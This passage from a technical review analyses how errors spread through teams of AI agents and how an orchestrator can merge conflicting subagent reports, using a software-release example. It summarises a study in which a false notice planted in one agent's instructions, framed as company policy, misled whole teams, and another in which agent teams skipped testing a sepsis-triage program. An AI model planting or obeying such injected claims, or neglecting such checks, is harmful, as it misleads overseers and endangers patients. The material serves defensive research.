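All three checks together caught 76.9% of false figures, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first alone, because the later checks mostly found figures that the first had already found. The other 23.1% escaped. Multiplying the three miss rates gives only 10.6%, because it assumes that the second check catches 51.7% of the figures that the first missed, and it caught far fewer. The data therefore support Singh and Pawar's main advice, to check at the first handoff, better than they support the Markov model.

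| Checks | False figures left in the final report | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The final check did so badly partly because the design included no later agent to correct any error it flagged. A final check that could send a report back would probably do better, though it would have to find the error first.

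Checking every handoff also lowered the reports' score for internal consistency to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with only a final check. In about a third of the cases where the program caught a false figure, the next agent removed it without putting in the correct one. This tradeoff is reasonable for an orchestrator because a missing number is easier to notice than a wrong one.

### Do later agents amplify errors or correct them?

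In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors tended to shrink along a chain of models. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a 0-to-1 score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. They also traced individual claims from one model to the next.

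| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deletions and needless corrections help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as the number of unsupported claims went down.

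Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the third, so the models apparently always worked in the same order, with the best-scoring model last. When a further test varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first, which suggests that at least part of the correction was real.

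In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a false notice about a moved data source in one agent's instructions, and in five of the six frameworks every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams that included reviewers. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message rarely reached the final result, but when they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in five of the frameworks.

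| Study | Source of the error | What later agents saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Planted figures about companies | The previous agent's text | 61% of false figures remained |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes on general topics | The prompt and all earlier answers | 55% of traced claims corrected or weakened |
| Xie and colleagues | A notice planted in an agent's instructions | Messages from connected agents | Every agent misled in five of six frameworks |

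These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, but it can't tell from general knowledge whether a company's costs were $63 billion or $71 billion, or whether a team has moved its data. Singh and Pawar's experiment shows the same difference. Depending on the model, judges without sources caught 71–98% of the false percentages, many of which were obviously implausible, but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts.

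Later agents probably correct the errors they can recognise or look up, and pass on the rest unless they happen to leave them out. This is a problem for an orchestrator deciding on a release, because test results and scan findings concern one particular version of the software, which no model learned about in training. An agent that can't open the log has little basis for doubting what an earlier agent wrote about it.

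### One mistake that looks like several confirmations

An early error does more harm if it reaches the orchestrator by several routes. In the release case, suppose a preparatory agent scans the software with last month's list of vulnerabilities and writes "no known vulnerability" in the team's shared notes. A and C read the notes and report that *q*, the claim that the scan is clean, is true. B runs the scan again with today's list and finds a match. The orchestrator counts two votes to one for a clean scan, although neither A nor C ran a scan.

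Suppose such notes are right 90% of the time. If three subagents merely repeat one, its claim is still only 90% likely to be true. If each subagent would independently notice a false note 20% of the time, and never rejects a true one, three repetitions raise the probability to about 95%. If three independent scans, each 90% accurate, all supported a claim that was initially 50% likely to be true, they would raise its probability to 99.9%.

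In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an error did more damage when all the agents received it than when only one did. They tested six workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. Planting an error in the agents' shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The most accurate model was no safer, losing 21 to 33 points across the workflows when every agent saw the error.

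They also tried to predict how far an error would spread from how each agent responds to it. Their method, REPA, has three steps:

1. Run each question with and without a planted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change.
2. Use these pairs to estimate how changes upstream combine in an agent's input, and how a change in its input alters its output. Each estimate is a matrix, because one type of error can lead to another, as when a false fact prompts an agent to invent a detail.
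3. Multiply the estimates along each path through the workflow, and add up the paths.

Suppose a single number describes how much of a change each agent passes on. If A and C each pass on 0.8 of a change in the notes, and the orchestrator passes on 0.5 of what it receives from each of them, the predicted effect on the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If only A had read the notes, the predicted effect would be 0.4.

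REPA's predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a regression that goes directly from the planted error to the final output. Its advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25. An orchestrator could therefore use REPA to decide where to check first, but not to estimate how likely the final answer is to be wrong. In one test where Yu and colleagues disabled an agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% when using only local changes.

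### Which arrangement of agents spreads errors least?

Xie and colleagues model a team as a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on a given error in round *t*. An agent adopts the error from any one misled agent it reads with probability β per round, and drops it again with probability δ. Then

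*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product runs over the agents *j* that *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one source.

While few agents have adopted the error, it tends to grow if

βρ(*A*) > δ

Here *A* is the table of who reads whom, and its *spectral radius* ρ(*A*) measures how strongly the team's messages feed back on themselves. ρ(*A*) is 4 if five agents all read one another, and 2 if one central agent exchanges messages with four others that don't talk to each other. For teams where everyone talks to everyone, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With five agents, βρ(*A*) would be 1.48, about 60 times δ, so slightly better self-correction would not stop the spread.

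The criterion doesn't work for a one-way pipeline, where no message returns to the agent that sent it. In such a pipeline ρ(*A*) is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last, as it did in Singh and Pawar's financial reports. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk.

The experiments also show that the position of the error matters. In LangGraph, a framework with a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7%. In CrewAI, another such framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. An orchestrator, which is this kind of central agent, can stop many of its workers' mistakes. But if it wrongly tells every subagent that the tests have passed, that error can spread to the whole team.

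*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose agents work independently and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many mistakes.

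Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams on 37.0%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. A failure ratio of 17.2 would be impossible, because even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues reported failure ratios of 1.1 to 1.3 across the designs. They also found that their amplification figure did not significantly predict performance after accounting for other factors.

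*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same two figures next to a theorem on how large the ratio can be. Suppose *n* agents do separate subtasks, each fails independently with probability *p*, and one failure spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*, so it fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. With four agents and *p* = 10%, the team fails 34% of the time, or 18.5% if an orchestrator catches half of the errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues used teams of at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of this kind either.

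Their task results are more useful. The table gives the change in performance relative to a single agent.

| Team design | Financial analysis | Planning in a game | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | +57% | −70% | −15% |
| Orchestrator | +81% | −50% | −3% |
| All agents talk to one another | +75% | −42% | −5% |
| Orchestrator, and agents also talk | +73% | −39% | −2% |

The task mattered more than the design. Financial analysis can be split into separate questions about filings, news and operations, while each step of a plan depends on the one before. The poor results for independent agents are weak evidence against independent reports, because that design just joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.

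### Agents in teams check less

Errors can also spread because each agent assumes that checking is somebody else's job. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the models had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose a trade-off. Either one agent built the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders.

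The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's. The share fell by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only 1 and 5 with two less capable models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on a new task.

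Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, and fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84%, to 4 points. This is good evidence that the behaviours caused most of the gap, but it isn't proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours instead of controlling them. The model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's outcome beforehand, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the recommender task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

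Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file.

No aggregation rule can make up for checks that nobody ran. If eight coders each report that their module works, their reports are consistent and may all be true, even though the whole program still misses patients. In the release case, an orchestrator could ask one subagent about the tests and another about the scan, then derive *r* even though no one examined the whole release. The orchestrator should assign one subagent to examine the finished software and give it the authority to act on what it finds.

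### What a merger can do with provenance records

*Provenance* is a record of which model, tool, document or earlier agent a claim came from. Singh and Pawar's agents passed on no such record. Singh and Pawar note that handoffs with structured fields and citations might prevent the problem they measured, but they didn't test this.

Xie and colleagues did test a system that traces claims. It sits between the agents and handles each message as follows:

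1. Split the message into single claims.
2. Compare each claim with those already confirmed, using a graph that records every claim's source and which claims support or contradict it.
3. Pass on claims that follow from confirmed ones, and return claims that contradict them to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
4. Mark the remaining claims as uncertain. Depending on the setting, check none of them, only those from central agents, or all of them against outside evidence.

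| Uncertain claims checked | Runs whose result avoided the planted error | Tokens per usable, error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 21,000 |
| Those from central agents | 93% | 31,000 |
| All | 94% | 58,000 |
| No tracing, agents review their own messages | 32% | 13,000 |

The 89% figure is an average over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. In LangGraph, when the claim appeared as company policy, the cheapest setting stopped it in only 58% of runs. The system also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built, and few teams will have one that covers their software.

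Tracing worked only because the system also held claims back. When Xie and colleagues turned off this blocking but kept the rest of the system, 3% of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no protection. But if a false claim is ever confirmed, blocking will make the system reject true claims that contradict it.

An orchestrator that merges reports can use the same records to count evidence instead of reports. In the release case, it would see from them that A and C both took *q* from the shared notes. If it gives each of their votes on *q* half weight, the sum rule's totals for (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) change from 4, 4, 4 and 5 to 4, 3, 4 and 4. B's report now has the lowest total and wins, so the vulnerability blocks the release. If the orchestrator also leaves out *r*, which only follows from the other two claims, the claim that the tests pass wins by two votes to one,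 and the scan result is tied with one source on each side. The orchestrator then has good reason to repeat the scan.

The records also let the orchestrator withdraw exactly the claims that depend on a bad source. Once it learns that the notes used last month's list, it drops A's and C's opinions on *q*. It also drops A's verdict that the release is safe, because that verdict needed a clean scan. It keeps C's verdict that the release is unsafe, because that verdict rests on a failed test. The reports become (1,?,?), (1,0,0) and (0,?,0), and the sum rule returns (1,0,0) with a total distance of only 1. Without the records, the orchestrator would have to discard A's and C's reports entirely or ask both subagents to start again.

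Provenance covers only what passes through the system, so it can't show that two models learned the same mistake in training. An agent may also rely on a claim without mentioning it, and if asked later where it got a claim, it may name a plausible source that it never opened. A more reliable method is for the software that runs the agents to log which files and messages each one received. That log may include sources an agent ignored, which can make two reports look more dependent than they are, but it won't miss a shared note that both agents read.

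## When should the orchestrator leave a conflict unresolved?

The release case ended in a three-way tie under the sum rule, and the rules that broke the tie used no new information about the software. The orchestrator could also leave the tie unbroken. It has four alternatives to a single merged answer.

| Alternative | Result in the release case |
|---|---|
| Report a set of possible answers | (1,1,1), (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) |
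| Accept only the agreed claims | No verdict on *p*, *q* or *r* |
| Gather more evidence | Rerun the tests and the scan, which settles all three claims |
| Pass the matter to a person | An engineer receives the three reports and decides |

A list of tied answers alone doesn't show how likely each one is. Under the earlier assumptions, with each finding 90% likely to be right, (1,1,1) has a probability of 81%, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) have 9% each, and (0,0,0) has 1%. An orchestrator that can estimate these probabilities should report them with the list.

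The orchestrator gains almost nothing here by accepting only the claims the subagents agree on, because at least one subagent supports each claim and at least one rejects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the merged result in belief merging contains whatever is true in all the selected answers. In this tie, the only thing true in all of them is that at least one check passes. If only (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) had tied, the orchestrator could have accepted that the tests pass and left just the scan and the release open.

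Rerunning the checks is the most useful alternative here, because *r* depends only on *p* and *q*, and programs can check both. An engineer who only read the reports would mostly add a fourth opinion.

### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking

A simple rule is to answer if the probability of being wrong times the harm of a mistake is lower than the harm of asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses this as a threshold. An agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − (harm of asking)/(harm of a mistake). If a mistake is four times as harmful as asking, the threshold is 75%.

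Suppose that shipping unsafe software wastes 100 hours of work, blocking a safe release wastes 20, asking an engineer takes 5, and each rerun takes 1. Suppose also that the engineer and the reruns are always right. With the probabilities above, the release is 81% likely to be safe.

| Action | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.19 × 100 = 19 |
| Block now | 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 |
| Ask an engineer | 5 |
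| Rerun the tests, then the scan if the tests pass | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

The orchestrator should rerun the checks. If it has to decide immediately, it should block the release, even though the software is probably safe.

If all three subagents had reported (1,1,1), the release would be 99.7% likely to be safe. Shipping would then lose about 0.3 hours in expectation, which is less than a single rerun takes. But if the subagents were copies that always agree, their unanimous report would leave the probability at 81%, and the reruns would still be worthwhile.

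The person or model that the orchestrator asks can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. Once the agent has finished its own work, it should hand over the task if its probability of being right is below *h* − (cost of asking)/(cost of a mistake), where *h* is the probability that the stronger model is right. With costs of 5 and 100, the threshold is 90% if *h* is 95%, but only 75% if *h* is 80%. An agent that is 81% sure should therefore ask if *h* is 95% and answer if *h* is 80%.

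Shaikh also explains why it can help to gather evidence before deciding whether to ask. New evidence can change what the agent should do, even though it doesn't change the agent's confidence on average. For example, after the test rerun, the probability that the release is safe will be either 90% or zero. The average is still 81%, but a failed test settles the decision at once.

The rule is easy to apply, but estimating the probability of being right is harder. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss in terms of this estimate's calibration, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated rule.

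Language models don't apply the rule reliably on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on cases of that type, then asked the model to act on its own prediction or pass the case to a human. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would pass half its cases to a human. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would pass more than half their cases to a human even if the predictor were perfect. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

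When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake carries four times the penalty of asking, and letting it reason longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. A fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model made almost no errors when the prompt included the accuracy, but was right only about 84% of the time without it.

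Orchestrators will therefore behave very differently when given an instruction such as "ask if you are unsure". Once the probability and the costs are known, ordinary code can apply the threshold without training. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system built this way. A separate model estimates whether each decision is right, and the system sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. The cost of asking is the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay.

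### Agreement as a filter

An orchestrator without a good probability estimate can instead answer only when all its sources agree. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with four models on 200 questions that require facts from several documents. Each model could search for and read documents before answering, and it attempted every question ten times. The table compares a single run, a majority vote of three runs, and answering only when all three agree. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the majority vote's accuracy on questions where the three runs disagreed.

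| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Questions answered | Vote when runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while answering only on full agreement raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because accuracy under full agreement covers only the questions that were answered. Requiring full agreement doesn't produce more right answers. For every 100 questions with Claude, voting gave about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, while requiring full agreement gave 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones and left 38 questions for someone else to answer.

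A constructed example shows why the same three runs can work poorly as a vote but well as a filter. Suppose each run is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and chooses at random between two answers on the other half. A single run is then right 72.5% of the time. Majority voting raises accuracy to about 99% on the easy half but leaves it at 50% on the hard half, so overall accuracy rises only to 74.6%. However, all three runs agree on 86% of the easy questions and only 25% of the hard ones, so disagreement helps identify the hard questions even though it doesn't show which answer is right. Answering only when all three agree gives 88.7% accuracy on 55% of the questions, close to Llama's results.

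Mehta attributes this to systematic errors by agents that act in several steps. If a run searches for the wrong person at its second step, everything after that builds on the mistake. When most runs make the same mistake, the vote returns their wrong answer. But if even one run takes a different path to a different answer, the filter detects a problem.

The filter misses errors on which every run agrees. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model took at most two different paths in ten runs and its most common answer was still wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so the most accurate model's errors were the hardest to detect this way. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised Claude's accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.4%. The true share of these errors may be somewhat lower, because about 30% of those on the hardest questions were correct answers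 written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Gemini's result is harder to explain. Mehta attributes it to a high rate of consistent errors relative to the rate of correct answers despite inconsistent runs. But by that measure GPT-5 should have done worse than Gemini, yet it gained 8.5 points. An orchestrator should therefore test the filter on questions with known answers before relying on it.

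When Claude's runs disagreed, the vote was wrong 27% of the time, so the orchestrator should ask someone who is always right if a mistake is more than about 3.7 times as bad as asking. When the runs agreed, they were wrong 12% of the time, so it should ask about those questions too if a mistake is more than about 8 times as bad. Between these two figures, the best policy is to ask only when the runs disagree (the filter). For Gemini the range is only about 3.4 to 3.8, because agreement among its runs is weak evidence that they are right.

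Disagreement between runs was a better sign of a wrong answer than the models' stated confidence. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, disagreement picked out the wrong one 65–74% of the time for three of the models. Stated confidence did so 48–55% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The orchestrator has to let the runs finish before comparing them, because agreement after two steps predicted the final result barely better than chance.

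### A set of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply it to groups of agents as follows:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages the agents' probabilities.
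2. On *n* calibration questions with known answers, the system records the *shortfall*, which is 1 minus the pooled probability of the right answer.
3. It sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses it will tolerate. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose shortfall is no greater than the cutoff.

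If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person as a shortlist. If none remain, it requests a full review.

Suppose an orchestrator has 19 past releases with known results and tolerates 10% misses. It ranks their shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that shortfall is 0.8, the orchestrator keeps every answer with a pooled probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In the release case, suppose each subagent gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three permitted answers 0.1. The pooled probability is then 0.3 for each submitted report and 0.1 for (0,0,0), so the orchestrator keeps the three reports and passes them to a person.

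If the new case is like the old ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the shortfalls are ranked, so it is no greater than the cutoff at least 18 times out of 20. This guarantee doesn't require the agents' probabilities to be accurate, because overconfident agents produce larger shortfalls on the calibration questions, which raises the cutoff and enlarges the sets.

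The guarantee has three important limits:

- **The new cases must resemble the calibration cases.** Technically they must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would make no difference to the statistics. A rewritten product or a new kind of vulnerability can break this assumption.
- **The guarantee is an average over all questions.** If half the sets contain one answer that is right 90% of the time, and the other half always include the right answer, coverage is 95%. But the system acts alone only on the first half, where it is wrong 10% of the time.
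- **The number of discussion rounds must be fixed in advance.** Stopping as soon as one answer remains is not covered.

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss ten-option questions in eight subjects over four rounds. The answer sets were meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time, and they did so 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, including on two further benchmarks. All three agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 586 of the 4,158 test questions in the eight subjects. The table shows how often the final set contained more than one answer, which would have sent the question to a person.

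| Subject | Average answers in the set | Unanimous and wrong: sent to a person | Unanimous and right: sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.01 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 1.27 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 3.84 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 6.91 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight | – | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The overall figure of 81.9% is less impressive than it looks. In law, the method caught nearly every unanimous error because it sent nearly every question to a person, with a shortlist of about seven options out of ten. If it stopped at the first round that left one answer, it acted alone on 6.2% of law questions. In mathematics, the most probable answer alone was right almost often enough to meet the 95% target, so the sets rarely contained a second answer and the method missed most unanimous errors. The method was best at separating right answers from wrong ones in physics.

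Across all eight subjects, the system would have caught about 480 unanimous errors but also held back about 1,095 right answers. This is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about 3.3 times as bad as having to ask.

Simpler rules did about as well. One rule, to act only when the most probable answer had a pooled probability of at least 95%, blocked 79.4% of the unanimous errors but also 26.8% of the right answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the benefits of their method are the guarantee and the shortlist. An orchestrator that needs neither can use the cutoff, but it still needs questions with known answers to check how well the cutoff works.

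### How much agreement should a partial answer require?

An orchestrator that accepts only agreed claims must decide how much agreement to require. Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, called the demand for a complete answer "strong and unnatural", because a group may have no reason to take a position on every claim. But dropping that demand doesn't let the orchestrator use majority votes if it decides each claim separately.

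Suppose the orchestrator applies one rule to every claim and every denial, counting only the reports on that claim. It also accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted, a property called *deductive closure*. In the release case, two votes can't be enough:

1. If two votes were enough, the orchestrator would accept *p* (A and B) and *q* (A and C).
2. Since *r* follows from *p* and *q*, it would have to accept *r* too, although only A supports it.
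3. The rule is the same for every claim, so A's support alone would always be enough. If the rule also treats all subagents equally, so would C's.
4. The orchestrator would then accept both A's claim that the tests pass and C's claim that they fail.

A claim is accepted only when all three subagents support it. More generally, if two groups of sources can each get any claim accepted, the sources that belong to both groups can do so on their own. Repeating this step leads to one smallest group with that power. Dietrich and List (2006) prove in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* that, on agendas like this one, the only rules that meet these demands and return any unanimous report unchanged are *oligarchies*, which accept exactly the claims that every member of some fixed group accepts. The rule is a dictatorship if the group has one member, and the group must include every source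 if the rule treats all sources equally.

If the rule may differ from claim to claim, the result holds only for more closely connected agendas, such as rankings of several options. Other rules are then possible in the release case, such as the earlier one that accepts a claim if every report does and otherwise rejects it.

An orchestrator that requires unanimity will leave many claims unresolved. If 20 subagents judge a claim independently and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

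The orchestrator can avoid this problem by giving up deductive closure and using the supermajority rule described earlier. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, point out that such a rule satisfies all the other usual conditions. They also prove that, on linked claims, any consistent rule that isn't a dictatorship must make it harder to accept a claim than to leave it unaccepted.

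The other option is to decide the claims together. In the earlier example with four reports, the supermajority rule accepted both checks but left the release open, whereas the sum rule returns only (1,1,1). If the sum rule ends in a tie, the orchestrator can accept what all the tied answers have in common, which is always consistent and deductively closed.

### Attaching a minority report

An orchestrator that has to choose can still pass on the disagreement. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, describes a system in which four agents with different roles propose options, challenge them and score them. It always ends with a "decision packet" that contains:

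- the chosen option and the reasons for it
- objections that the agents did not resolve
- a minority report with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence
- the next steps
- conditions for reopening the decision

If the agents haven't converged when the permitted rounds run out, a fixed procedure picks an option. This happened in about half the sessions.

Prakash compared the system with simpler ones on 45 tasks, using a model judge that scored answers out of ten. The system averaged 8.24, compared with 8.84 for a single agent, and used about 62 times as many tokens. It beat the single agent only on five tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives, 9.56 to 9.25. On routine decisions, it scored 5.39 and the single agent scored 7.88.

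The system produced a minority report in 98% of cases, mostly because its design requires one, while the simpler systems never did. Prakash measured whether the reports were present, not whether the dissenters were right or whether anyone made a better decision after reading them. The single agent listed more objections per task, 7.3 compared with 3.8.

The case for minority reports therefore doesn't depend on this resource-intensive procedure, because an orchestrator can write one from the subagent reports it already has, with no further discussion. In the release case, the orchestrator might write that the release is on hold, that B matched a component to a known vulnerability, that C saw a test fail, and that A found neither problem. It should name the vulnerability and the test, and state that the decision will be reopened once both checks have been rerun on the current version.
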